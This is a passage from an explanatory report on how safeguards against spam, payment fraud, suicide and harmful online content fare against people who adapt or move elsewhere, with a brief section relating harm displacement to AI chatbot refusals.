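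A provider can also make the easiest disguises stop working. In November 2023, Google described RETVec, a new component of Gmail's spam filter that converts text into numbers before a classifier examines it. Spammers often disguise words by altering individual characters, and Google designed RETVec to be resilient to such changes. After a year of testing, Google reported that RETVec had raised the spam detection rate by 38%, lowered the false alarm rate by 19.4% and cut the classifier's use of specialised AI chips by 83%. Moving a filter's threshold usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so a fall in both suggests that the filter had become better at telling spam from innocent mail. Google did not publish the underlying rates. If the 38% is a relative increase, the old version can have caught no more than about 72% of the spam in the comparison.

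### AI-written spam

RETVec addresses altered characters, but a spammer with an AI model can rewrite the whole message in correct and varied prose. This makes alterations easier, so in the 2004 model it becomes worthwhile to disguise messages that a spammer would once have left unchanged.

Spammers have quickly adopted AI models to write their emails. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) covers hundreds of thousands of malicious emails detected by the security company Barracuda. The researchers calibrated three AI-text detectors using emails sent before ChatGPT was launched, almost none of which an AI model could have written. By a conservative estimate, AI models were writing at least 51% of the spam by April 2025. The share was 14% for business email compromise, a more targeted fraud in which the sender usually poses as a colleague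 or supplier.

Hao and colleagues found signs that attackers used AI to polish their wording and to produce several versions of the same message. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) describes the second practice as A/B testing, which marketers use to see which version of a message works best. If spammers keep the versions that get past filters or attract more replies, they are applying optimisation pressure, and AI makes the variants much easier to produce. But Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, told Shein that AI-generated spam was not worrying as long as it remained text-based.

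The study shows what spammers send, but it cannot show whether AI-written messages get through filters more often, because Barracuda had caught every email in the sample.

Defenders can use AI models too. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) reports a test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, as a detector of phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or money. The model classified 381 emails with 97.25% accuracy and no false alarms, so it missed about ten phishing emails. The test used a fixed set of emails, so phishers had no chance to rewrite them in response.

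### What a message earns

A spam campaign makes money only if r × m is greater than c, where r is the chance that a message leads to a sale, m is the sender's income from a sale, and c is the cost of sending a message. A filter reduces r because a message that never reaches an inbox cannot lead to a sale.

Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured r for a real campaign. They infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its messages to point to a copy of the advertised online pharmacy. When a visitor tried to check out, the copy displayed an error instead of taking payment, and the researchers counted the attempt as a sale.

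Over 26 days, Storm sent about 350 million of these messages. Roughly a quarter reached the recipients' mail servers, and most of those never reached an inbox. In the researchers' test accounts, only about seven in 100,000 of the pharmacy messages sent to Gmail reached the inbox, and none of those sent to Hotmail did. The campaign produced 10,522 visits to the site and 28 sales worth a total of $2,731.88, or about one sale for every 12 million messages.

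The income comes to about $7.90 per million messages, or roughly $4 if the sender keeps half, as was common in the trade. Kanich and colleagues cite a market price of just under $80 per million for sending spam, about 20 times the $4 figure. They inferred that Storm's operators were probably running the pharmacy campaign themselves, since a customer paying the market price would have lost money. On this view, the main cost was the labour of building and maintaining the network, perhaps equivalent to two or three good programmers.

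Kanich and colleagues estimated that they had intercepted only 1.5% of Storm's activity, and that the whole pharmacy campaign brought in about $7,000 a day. They warned other researchers not to apply these rates to different campaigns, and 28 sales is a small sample. But the calculation shows how a business can survive when filters stop almost everything it sends. It also suggests that a business with such thin margins could be vulnerable to a modest increase in costs.

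AI may widen those margins for some kinds of email. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, an experiment with 7,700 participants, researchers used web searches and an AI model to tailor an email to each person. These emails attracted almost three times as many clicks as generic ones, and personalising them cost very little. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* uses an economic analysis, rather than records of criminals' earnings, to estimate that automation can make large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. Both r and the cost of writing convincing messages have therefore moved in the attacker's favour.

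### What it costs to replace a lost resource

Besides a way to send messages, a spammer needs a website address, a computer to host the site, a supplier of goods and a bank that will accept card payments. Losing any of these interrupts sales, but some are much harder to replace than others.

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced spam advertising medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software to the banks that processed the payments. They collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam, visited the sites, and made more than 100 purchases. Only 13 banks handled the 76 purchases for which they obtained transaction records. Three banks handled payments for the goods advertised in over 95% of the spam in the study.

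Levchenko and colleagues argue that defenders should judge an intervention by its cost to them and by the damage it does to the spammer's business. That damage is the replacement cost plus the revenue lost while the spammer arranges the replacement.

| Resource | How concentrated it was | What a replacement required |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | One registrar had sold almost 40% of the advertised domains | Under $1 each in bulk, with about 900 accredited registrars to choose from |
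| Web hosting | One provider hosted just over 10% of the sites' web servers | As little as $30 a month, with thousands of providers to choose from |
| Bank account | Three banks handled payment for over 95% of the goods | At least five days, money held back by the payment provider, and one of the few banks willing to accept the business |

The table shows why concentration alone is a poor guide. One registrar accounted for a large share of the domains, but if it had cut the spammers off, they could have switched to another cheaply. The banks were also concentrated, but they were hard to replace. Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders over the next four months and found that many sellers had changed banks, but only one bank was new to the study. The other sellers that moved had chosen from the same small group.

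McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) explain in *Priceless* that payment providers commonly hold back 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days, in case customers demand refunds. A seller taking $10,000 a day would have between $90,000 and $180,000 tied up, and could lose all of it if the bank closed the account after a complaint. Five days without card payments would cost up to another $50,000 in sales. The same seller could replace a suspended domain within minutes for a few dollars.

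Defenders can also raise the price of a resource without removing it. Google (2015) studied what criminals need to register accounts in bulk, and used the findings to make Google accounts 30–40% more expensive on the black market. The increase deters only criminals who make less than that amount in profit on each account, but the rest pay it again for every account they have to replace.

### What happened when the card networks acted

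In 2011 Visa tightened its rules for banks that served online pharmacies and other high-risk sellers, and raised the fines for breaking them. Companies whose products spammers were counterfeiting also began to use a faster complaints process. An investigator bought something from a site, the card network used the transaction to identify the seller's bank, and the bank had to act or risk a fine.

McCoy and colleagues followed 40 sales organisations through this period, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling software. They attempted 676 purchases over two years and obtained the dates of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the account named in the complaint went out of use within 30 days. A purchase costing a few tens of dollars could therefore eliminate an account that took weeks to replace.

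The effect on the sellers was less uniform. McCoy and colleagues looked at what happened to the researchers' next purchases after a seller's account fell out of use. Sellers switched to another account at the same bank in 36% of cases without a complaint and about 11% of cases with one. Among software sellers, no further purchase succeeded after six of the 16 accounts that had received complaints (38%), compared with 18% of the accounts that had not. For pharmacies the figures were 13% and 18%, so complaints did not make purchases more likely to stop. Pharmacies instead moved to a new bank after 25 of 32 accounts with complaints (78%), compared with 66 of 141 without (47%).

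These numbers are small, and the difference for software could be due to chance. The failed purchases are also hard to interpret, because some sellers had begun to recognise and reject investigators' orders. But the sellers' messages support the finding on software. One organisation told its advertisers it was closing while it looked for a new way to process payments, and a member of an underground forum wrote that "all OEM affiliate programs have closed", referring to the pirated software trade.

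McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference largely to persistence. A major software company complained about every organisation selling its products and pursued each new account as it appeared, so a bank that accepted one of these sellers could expect trouble almost immediately. Complaints against pharmacies covered a smaller share of a larger, more profitable market, which left sellers time to recover between closures. Two software organisations also survived by dropping the complaining company's products and continuing to sell those of other companies.

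Sellers' adaptations had drawbacks even when they worked. Some pharmacies began asking new customers for photo identification to keep investigators out, and one advertiser reported that only about 10% of orders were now going through. Others misreported their type of business to the card networks. The share of pharmacy transactions with the wrong category rose from about 10% in 2010 to almost 70% in the last two months of the study. Misreporting helped sellers get accounts, but it broke the networks' rules and gave banks another reason to close those accounts. Some software sellers turned to PayPal and Bitcoin after losing card payments, apparently without success.

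## Whether blocked harm moves elsewhere

Some of the harm that the card networks blocked only moved elsewhere. For example, two sellers of pirated software switched to other companies' products. Criminologists call it displacement when blocked harm moves to another target, method or place.

Let b be the share of a harm that a safeguard blocks, and d the share of the blocked harm that moves. Then

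net reduction = b × (1 − d).

A safeguard that blocks 80% of a harm reduces the total by 72% if a tenth of the blocked harm moves elsewhere, but by only 20% if three quarters of it does. An operator who counts blocked cases learns how much harm the safeguard blocked, but not how much of it moved. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), the British banking industry stopped 70p of every £1 of unauthorised fraud that criminals attempted in 2025. But if a criminal fails with two stolen cards and buys the same goods with a third, blocking the first two payments has not reduced the harm.

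To estimate d, one needs to know how much harm would have occurred without the safeguard:

d = (actual harm elsewhere − expected harm elsewhere) / (expected harm at the blocked point − actual harm there).

Nobody can observe the two expected figures, and the answer can change a great deal with the assumptions behind them.

### Chip cards

Criminals can copy the data on a bank card's magnetic stripe and make a counterfeit card to use in shops. A chip is much harder to copy, but it gives no protection when someone types a stolen card number into a website. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) covers a period when chip cards were spreading through the United States. In-person card fraud came to $3.7 billion in 2015 and dropped to $2.9 billion the next year. Over the same two years, remote card fraud grew by $1.2 billion, to $4.6 billion.

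Remote fraud rose by more than in-person fraud fell, but Americans were also buying more online. Remote credit card payments grew 16.6 percent in 2016, according to PYMNTS's *Number Of Remote Card Payments Rose 16.6 Percent Last Year*. Fraud rates allow for this growth. Per $10,000 of payments, in-person fraud fell from $12.17 to $9.34 and remote fraud rose from $15.45 to $18.71, according to the Federal Reserve.

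If both rates had stayed at their 2015 levels, the payments people made in 2016 would have produced about $3.8 billion of each kind of fraud. Actual remote fraud was about $0.8 billion higher than that and in-person fraud about $0.9 billion lower, so d was about 0.9. On this estimate, growth in online payment explains a third of the increase in remote fraud, and the rest of the increase offset most of the reduction in fraud that the chips achieved in shops. The combined fraud rate fell only slightly, from $13.55 to $13.45 per $10,000.

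An estimate of 0.9 is too high if remote fraud was already rising for other reasons, such as thefts of card numbers from retailers. It also covers only one year, while British figures cover a longer period. UK Finance reports that counterfeit card losses fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025, and that criminals typically use the remaining counterfeits in countries that have not adopted chips. Remote purchase fraud cost about the same in 2025 as in 2016, although people were spending much more by card. Losses from all card fraud fell from about 8.4p to 5.7p per £100 spent. At the 2016 rate, they would have been about £880 million in 2025 instead of £595 million. Banks introduced many other protections in those years, so the fall can't all be attributed to chips, but fraudsters did not recover everything they had lost.

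### Strong customer authentication

In 2020 the European Union began requiring strong customer authentication, in which payers prove their identity in two independent ways, such as with a password and a phone. The law exempts some payments, including small contactless ones. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, covers the European Economic Area, which is the EU and three neighbouring countries.

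In 2024, card payments within the EEA without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate, by value, of those with it. The fraud rate was about 17 times higher when the money went outside the EEA, where authentication may not be compulsory, than when it stayed in the payer's country. Payments to recipients outside the EEA made up 30% of card fraud by value.

These differences could mean that criminals moved to less protected payments, or that foreign websites had always attracted more fraud. Banks also choose which payments to check, which can make a useful check look harmful. Among credit transfers, in which customers send money directly from their bank accounts, fraud rates were higher with strong authentication than without it. The EBA and ECB attribute this to banks applying strong authentication to larger and riskier transfers.

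The EBA and ECB suggest that fraudsters may now target payments that qualify for common exemptions. They point out that most categories of remote card payment without strong authentication had fraud rates above 0.033%, the rate for all card payments. However, that rate includes in-person payments, which have very little fraud. The rate for all remote card payments was 0.091%, and the categories without strong authentication ranged from 0.01% to 0.17%, so some were below it and others above. These rates are therefore fairly weak evidence that fraudsters are seeking out exemptions.

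### Persuading victims to pay

Strong authentication can confirm that the right person is making a payment, but not that they have good reasons to. Criminals can persuade customers to reveal a one-time passcode or transfer the money themselves. In the EEA, such manipulation accounted for 65% of credit-transfer fraud by value in 2023 and 74% in 2024.

Credit-transfer fraud also grew by 24% in 2024, to €2.5 billion. Together with that shift, this means that losses from manipulation rose by about €500 million, while losses from other kinds of credit-transfer fraud fell by less than €100 million. Most of the rise in manipulation was therefore additional fraud rather than criminals switching from other methods, unless the other kinds would have grown sharply without the checks. Newer national figures also show growth. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179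 million in 2025* (2026) attributes the rise to larger losses, since the number of fraudulent payments barely changed. Austria's central bank, the OeNB (2026), put losses in the first half of 2026 at €50.8 million, 12% more than a year earlier but well below the €70 million lost in the second half of 2025.

British banks have tried to stop some of these scams with confirmation of payee, a check that compares the name a customer enters with the name on the receiving account. This can expose a criminal who poses as the customer's solicitor and supplies new account details. It does little for a customer who trusts a fake investment firm, because the name may well match. UK Finance separates redirection scams, in which the victim means to pay somebody legitimate, from scams in which the intended recipient is dishonest.

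| British losses, £ million | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments the customer did not authorise | 784 | 730 | 709 | 703 |
| Redirection scams | 220 | 284 | 198 | 139 |
| Dishonest-recipient scams | 201 | 299 | 262 | 437 |

Between 2021 and 2025, losses from redirection scams fell by £145 million and losses to dishonest recipients rose by £138 million. Both kinds of loss fell between 2021 and 2023, so the similar amounts don't show that nearly all the fraud moved from one kind to the other. Over the next two years, losses to dishonest recipients rose by three times as much as redirection losses fell, so a pound-for-pound move would explain only about a third of that increase. Some of the 2025 losses also came from scams that began earlier, because victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise what has happened.

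The figures don't isolate the effect of the name check either. Banks were also showing customers more warnings, and UK Finance thinks warnings and advertising probably explain the fall in scams by people posing as police or bank staff. Most banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check since October 2025, but the 2024 figures predate that requirement.

Since October 2024, British rules have also required banks to reimburse many victims. The rules cover transfers of up to £85,000 between UK accounts by individuals, charities and very small businesses. In the first year, banks returned 88% of losses covered by the rules. Across all scams in UK Finance's figures, including those outside the rules, banks returned 62% of losses in 2023, 56% in 2024 and 61% in 2025. In the EEA, by contrast, customers bore about 85% of credit-transfer fraud losses in 2024, according to the EBA (2025).

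Reimbursement moves the loss from the victim to the bank, and the criminal keeps the money. It may still reduce fraud by giving banks a stronger reason to prevent it, but total losses from these scams rose by 19% in 2025. Losses on international transfers, which the rules don't cover, rose by 40%, twice as fast as losses on the main domestic payment system. The rules may have pushed criminals towards international transfers, but losses there had already nearly doubled in 2024, when the rules were in force for less than three months.

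### Does crime always move?

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) tests the common objection that crime prevention just sends offenders somewhere else. It reviews 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which changes the circumstances in which people commit crimes, for instance with better locks or lighting. Of the 574 observations of whether crime had moved, 26% showed displacement, and 27% showed the opposite, a diffusion of benefit, in which crime also fell where the measure did not apply. When crime did move, the increase elsewhere was usually smaller than the original reduction.

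The 26% is the share of observations with signs of displacement, not an estimate of d. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, a university centre that publishes guides for police, explains that reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement, and recommends treating the percentages only as a general guide. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) also found that when policing concentrates on particular places, displacement is far from inevitable and a spread of benefits seems more likely.

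Evaluations can miss crime that moves far away or changes form, so the true amount of displacement may be higher. The reviews are still strong evidence that crime does not always move. They are also compatible with the high estimate for American chip cards, because someone with stolen card numbers can easily use them on a website instead, whereas a burglar who avoids one street has to travel to another and learn which houses are empty.

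### Barriers that prevent suicide

Suicide prevention, by comparison, has no adaptive opponent. People in a suicidal crisis may look for another way to act, but they don't profit from getting past a barrier or pass on what they learn to a criminal market. Some local authorities have still hesitated to build barriers because they expect people to go elsewhere.

*Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) combined before-and-after studies from high-income countries. Most of the studies looked at barriers at bridges. The table gives the results for places that restricted access without adding other measures, such as helpline signs.

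| Deaths by suicide | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| At the restricted site | −91% | −96% to −79% |
| At nearby sites of the same type | −1% | −28% to +38% |
| At other sites of the same type | −1% | −24% to +29% |
| At sites of a different or unspecified type | +19% | −10% to +58% |
| By the same method, anywhere in the study area | −23% | −35% to −8% |
| By other methods | +4% | −10% to +22% |
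| All suicides | −3% | −17% to +14% |

The restrictions prevented most deaths at the restricted sites. Deaths by the same method also fell overall, which would not have happened if people had simply gone to other sites. But the confidence intervals are wide enough to allow some displacement. Places of a different or unspecified type had about 12 deaths a year before the restrictions, so a 19% increase there, if real, would mean about two more deaths a year, compared with an average fall of about four a year at the restricted sites. Too and colleagues could not adjust for population growth, which may have made displacement look larger than it was.

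The studies also can't show whether the total number of suicides fell. The method that a barrier restricts may account for only about 5% of all suicides, so a 23% drop in suicides by that method would lower the total by about 1%. The uncertainty interval for all suicides is far too wide to detect a change that small.

An earlier meta-analysis by some of the same researchers found an increase in deaths at other sites, mostly because of one study of a barrier in Toronto. When the Toronto researchers later added more years of data, including periods with less media coverage of the site, they no longer found an increase elsewhere.

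Later individual studies have also been encouraging. Dwyer, Spittal and colleagues (2023), in *Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate*, found no deaths at an Australian bridge in the nearly 12 years after the state of Victoria installed a barrier there. Deaths by the same method fell by 65% across the state, with no sign of an increase elsewhere. They fell by 69% at other bridges, which suggests that something besides this barrier may have contributed to the statewide fall. *New Safety Nets Have Reduced Suicide Deaths At Golden Gate Bridge* reports a fall from 2.48 deaths a month before installation to 0.67 afterwards, but those results cover a much shorter period.

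### Why a modest obstacle can save a life

The most dangerous part of a suicidal crisis is often brief. An obstacle can therefore save a life even if a determined person could eventually get round it, provided that it lasts longer than the impulse or gives somebody time to help. Suppose that the share of people still in acute danger halves every h hours. After a delay of t hours, the share will be

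2^(−t/h).

If h is one hour, one person in eight is still in acute danger after a three-hour delay. These figures are illustrative, and real crises vary widely.

Too and colleagues offer two other explanations for the lack of displacement. People may not know of other sites, or a particular place may have a special meaning for them. In an earlier Australian study, more than 70% of those who died at frequently used sites lived over five kilometres away, which suggests that many had chosen the place for its reputation or meaning. Death counts can't distinguish these explanations from a passing impulse, and all three may apply.

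A fraudster will have much the same motive after three hours. Friction deters fraudsters mainly by adding to their costs, as the loss of a bank account did for spammers. In 2025 the average remote purchase fraud in Britain brought in £132, so a check that added £20 of work to each successful fraud would leave most of the profit. Such a check can still limit the damage. The average loss per case was £300 a decade earlier, and UK Finance credits passcodes and similar checks with lowering it, but the number of cases has more than doubled since 2016.

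### What carries over to AI safeguards

None of these studies involved AI, so they can't be used to estimate d for a chatbot's refusals or filters, but they suggest that d will vary widely between users. Someone who asks a chatbot to write an abusive message in a fit of anger may calm down before trying another one. A fraud ring will still want its scam messages tomorrow, and switching to another company's model may take only minutes. Refusing the angry user may therefore still be worthwhile even though card fraudsters persist, but the success of bridge barriers is no reason to expect the fraud ring to give up.

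A safeguard can still reduce harm when users move, if the alternative is less useful to them. Suppose that each displaced case does s times as much harm as it would have done originally. The formula becomes

net reduction = b × (1 − d × s).

If a company blocks 80% of a harm and three quarters of the blocked users go elsewhere, the change in total harm depends on how much damage the alternative does. Total harm falls by 50% if they move to a weaker model that does half as much damage, and by 20% if they move to an equally capable one. It rises by 10% if they move to a website that does one and a half times as much damage.

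Displacement also requires somebody to want what the safeguard blocks. Nobody wanted the crisis banner to disappear when a patient mentioned normal laboratory results, so correcting that fault displaces no harm, and d is zero. A refusal can displace harm even when the user is vulnerable and means no harm, because the user may continue the conversation somewhere less safe. A refusal may also close off a source of help, which a barrier does not do, so the evidence on barriers is a poor argument for making chatbots refuse to discuss suicide.

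A company can't estimate d from its own records alone, because they don't show what blocked users do on other services. Displacement in payment fraud is visible largely because many banks report their losses under common definitions. AI companies could pool comparable figures on misuse, or introduce a safeguard in some countries before others and compare the total harm in each.

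## Content moderation and users who adapt

When a platform blocks people's posts, they may go elsewhere or repost the same material in a different form. The platform then has to recognise an altered copy or an unfamiliar spelling. Platforms mainly rely on fingerprints of known images and videos, lists of blocked words and hashtags, and learned classifiers for posts nobody has reviewed before.

### Fingerprints of known material

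A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program computes from a file. The platform computes one for each upload and checks it against a database of fingerprints from material that moderators have already judged harmful. This saves moderators from judging every copy, but it can't catch anything new, including a sexual image that an AI model has just made.

An exact fingerprint (a cryptographic hash) changes completely if a single pixel changes. It almost never confuses two different files, but it misses any altered copy, even one that an app has only compressed. An approximate fingerprint (a perceptual hash) changes only slightly when the picture changes slightly. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, gives a simplified example in which a program turns the picture grey, divides it into a 5 × 5 grid and averages the brightness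 of each square. The program then writes a 1 or a 0 for each square, depending on whether the square is brighter or darker than the average, which produces a 25-digit code.

To compare two pictures x and y, the program counts the positions at which their codes, h(x) and h(y), differ. If d is that count, the pictures match when

d(h(x), h(y)) ≤ T,

where T is a threshold that the operator chooses. With T at 0, a copy escapes if one square has changed from dark to light. With T at 3, a copy escapes only if at least four squares have changed, but more innocent pictures will match. Only one of the 33.6 million possible codes is within a distance of 0 from a given code, while 2,626 are within a distance of 3.

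False matches are more common in practice than this count suggests, because many photographs have similar layouts. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large image collection for training AI models, reports this problem in duplicate removal, a task with no opponent. Pictures of a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug were wrongly matched by their fingerprints, since each showed a small object on a plain background.

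A larger database also produces more false matches. If each comparison has a chance f of a false match and the database holds N fingerprints, an innocent upload will produce f × N false matches on average. Even if f is one in ten million, a database of a million fingerprints could flag up to one innocent upload in ten.

Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, set 21 image-matching methods to about that rate of false matches and tested them on altered copies from a database of about 99,000 images. PDQ, an approximate fingerprint that Meta developed and released publicly, recognised 49.5% of the copies, and the best method recognised 75.5%. Nearly every method worked well after compression and resizing, but PDQ recognised no copies after some other routine edits. No one chose these edits in response to the matching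 system, so the misses occurred without an adaptive opponent. The percentages don't show how many copies a platform would miss, because the test did not weight the edits by how often people make them.

Loosening the match enough to resist deliberate alteration can produce a very large number of false matches. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2021) examines proposals to scan images on people's phones before a messaging app encrypts them, and estimates that thresholds loose enough to make evasion harder would probably flag more than a billion images a day. On a smaller service, human reviewers can catch some false matches. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) advises services to have people check a larger share of matches when they set the system to catch as much as possible.

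Accidental errors and deliberate evasion call for different policies on secrecy. Ofcom points out that keeping the details of a fingerprint system secret makes it harder to evade, while publishing them would help researchers find and reduce its accidental errors. Ofcom noted in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated deliberate evasion in laboratories, but that there was little evidence of how well it would work on a large scale.

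### The Christchurch video

In March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. The video had about 4,000 views when Facebook removed it. Facebook then fingerprinted the original so that its systems could remove similar copies automatically, according to *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019).

*A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019) reports that in the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies of the attack video at upload and removed about 300,000 more after people had posted them. Of the copies it found, Facebook therefore stopped about 80% before anyone could see them. That figure excludes copies Facebook never found.

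Facebook also found more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video. Rosen, then a Facebook vice president, said a core group of people had worked together to keep uploading versions edited to defeat Facebook's detection. He said many others had altered the video unintentionally, for example by filming a television or recording their own screen, and some websites had re-cut it to attract visitors. He did not say how many versions came from each source.

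On average, there were roughly 1,900 copies per version, so most uploads probably repeated an existing version. Fingerprinting each new version can stop later copies of it, whoever made the version. But people would have kept making screen recordings whether or not Facebook blocked the earlier ones, while the organised group had a reason to produce a new version each time Facebook blocked the last.

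Rosen contrasted the video with official Islamic State propaganda, which Facebook's matching had been very effective at stopping. That propaganda also has committed distributors, but mainstream broadcasters do not show it and few other people share it. The comparison suggests that unintentional alterations caused much of Facebook's difficulty in 2019, although the organised group received more of the blame.

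Facebook responded by matching the soundtrack as well, which caught some versions whose pictures had changed too much to match. It also shared the 800 versions with other companies through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, so that uploaders could not reuse them on those companies' platforms.

### Blocked words and hashtags

A word filter compares the text of a post or search with a list of banned words. If it finds a match, the platform can refuse the post, mask the word or return no search results. A simple filter misses a new spelling of a banned word because that spelling is not on the list. The operator can add it, but users can then invent another.

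To moderate communities that present eating disorders as a lifestyle rather than an illness, Instagram banned searches for several of their hashtags and attached warnings to others. *Thyghgapp* (Chancellor and colleagues, 2016) examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users adopted altered spellings of the restricted tags, which became more complex over time. Communities that used the altered tags showed 15–30% more participation and support for pro-eating-disorder content, and their other tags expressed more self-harm and vulnerability.

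These users had no money at stake, and many were probably ill, but together they behaved much like spammers. They tried new hashtag spellings, kept the ones that worked and shared them, since a hashtag is useful only if other people know to search for it. A platform that treated eating disorders purely as a health matter, with no adaptive opponent, would not have expected this behavior.

The increase in engagement does not prove that the restrictions backfired. The people who learned the new spellings may already have been the most committed, and less committed users may have drifted away. If a restriction drove out 60% of participants and the rest became 30% more active, total activity would fall by 48%, because 0.4 × 1.3 = 0.52. Chancellor and colleagues could not observe what the same communities would have done without the restrictions.

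*Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) describes later users who went further and stopped using hashtags and other written clues to connect their posts with pro-eating-disorder material. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) reports that some communities adopt ordinary words as codes, because a platform can't block those without also blocking innocent posts. The same paper points out that the meaning of sounds and images changes with popular culture, so some of the change happens without anyone trying to evade moderation.

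False alarms can also lead people to use coded language. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) reports a survey in which users described disguising harmless words because they feared TikTok would wrongly restrict their posts. Some wrote "alphabet mafia" for the LGBTQ+ community. A platform that treats every disguised word as evidence of a violation will penalise people who were only trying to avoid its earlier mistakes.

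### How quickly users respond

On Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, users can change their wording within the same conversation. Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, recorded about two million chat messages from four games in 2024 and 2025. Roblox had replaced part or all of about 88,000 of them with hash signs. The researchers then closely examined 12,612 messages to see how 94 users responded to this filtering. These users often reworded or rearranged their messages over the next few attempts, and some tried several variants.

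The hash signs help them do this by showing which words to change. The filter also judged messages largely in isolation, but some abuse, such as an adult gradually gaining a child's trust, is visible only across a whole conversation. Kaushik and Hasan recommend judging conversations instead. Because doing this for every user would be expensive, they suggest reserving a slower, more capable model for people whose messages the filter has repeatedly masked.

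The 94 users all had at least seven masked messages, so the study can't show how many filtered users try again. It also doesn't show that a whole community adapts that quickly. A single player can try a new wording immediately and see whether another player understands it, but a new hashtag takes longer to become useful because many people have to learn it.

The need to be understood also limits how far users can disguise a message. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) tested this with 700 examples of disguised language about COVID-19 misinformation, at five levels of disguise. Heavier disguise made the examples harder to detect, but also harder to understand. If D is the chance of detection at a given level of disguise and R is the chance that a reader understands the message, the chance that it both gets through and makes sense is

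(1 − D) × R,

assuming that the two are independent. Suppose that a filter catches 90% of plain messages, which everyone understands. Only 10% will succeed. A moderate disguise that cuts detection to 40% and understanding to 80% raises success to 48%, while a heavy one that cuts them to 5% and 20% brings it back down to 19%.

These figures are illustrative, and the experiment used AI models in place of human readers. A community can also teach its members a code, which raises R for them without making the message clearer to outsiders. A moderator who learns the code can understand the messages as well as members do, but has to keep up as the code changes.

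### Classifiers and unfamiliar posts

A learned classifier can use the surrounding words or the rest of an image, so changing one spelling may not be enough to evade it. A new disguise works only if it lowers the post's score below the threshold for action. Retraining the classifier helps only until users change the disguise again.

Classifiers can also fail badly even when nobody disguises the content. Facebook's systems did not recognise the live Christchurch broadcast as violent. Rosen explained that the systems needed thousands of examples of similar footage, which is rare, and had to distinguish it from live video games. If they had flagged thousands of games, reviewers might have missed the real attack among them. User reports did not make up for the failure, because the first one arrived 12 minutes after the broadcast ended.

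A platform may also leave harmful posts online because it doesn't spend enough on reviewing them. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues used 540,000 tweets, labeled by trained native speakers, to represent a full day on Twitter, now X. Five months after posting, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Twitter was only slightly more likely to have removed hateful tweets than other tweets, and much less likely to have removed them than scams or adult content.

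Automated classifiers couldn't reliably decide which tweets were hateful, but they were good at ranking hateful tweets near the top of a list for human reviewers. Tonneau and colleagues simulated reviewers working from such a list and found that Twitter's existing staff would have prevented little exposure to hate. A larger staff could have prevented much more, at a cost far below the fines that regulators could impose. The researchers therefore attribute the exposure to how resources are allocated rather than to technical limits.

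Twitter removed scams far more often than hateful posts, even though scammers have a stronger financial reason to evade moderation than most people who post hate. Scams may be easier to recognise, but the comparison still shows why a low removal rate is poor evidence of an adaptive opponent. Before blaming evasion, an operator should check whether the missed posts had been disguised.

### What platforms' figures measure

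Platforms often publish a proactive rate, which Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* defines as the share of the violating content it acted on that it found before users reported it. This is easy to mistake for the share of harmful posts that a platform catches. If A is the number of posts the platform found first, B the number it acted on after a report and M the number it missed, then

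proactive rate = A / (A + B)

share caught = (A + B) / (A + B + M).

Suppose that users post 1,000 harmful messages. The platform finds 198 itself, acts on two more after user reports and misses 800. Its proactive rate, the share of the messages it acted on that it found itself, is 99%, but it has caught only 20% of the harmful messages. If new coded language then hides 100 of the 198, the proactive rate falls only to 98%, while the share caught halves to 10%. Members of a community that wants the material are unlikely to report it, so evasion may hardly affect the published proactive rate.

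TikTok removed about 175 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, 99.1% of them before anyone reported them, according to IT-Online, a South African news site. TikTok later reinstated 8.4 million. Meta removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before a report, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Both percentages count only content that was removed, so they don't show whether TikTok catches a larger share of harm than Meta, or whether either company catches most of it.

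The number of removals also depends on policy. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook removed far fewer hateful posts after Meta rewrote its hate speech rules and limited its proactive searches to the most serious violations. The drop in removals therefore isn't evidence that people were posting less hate.

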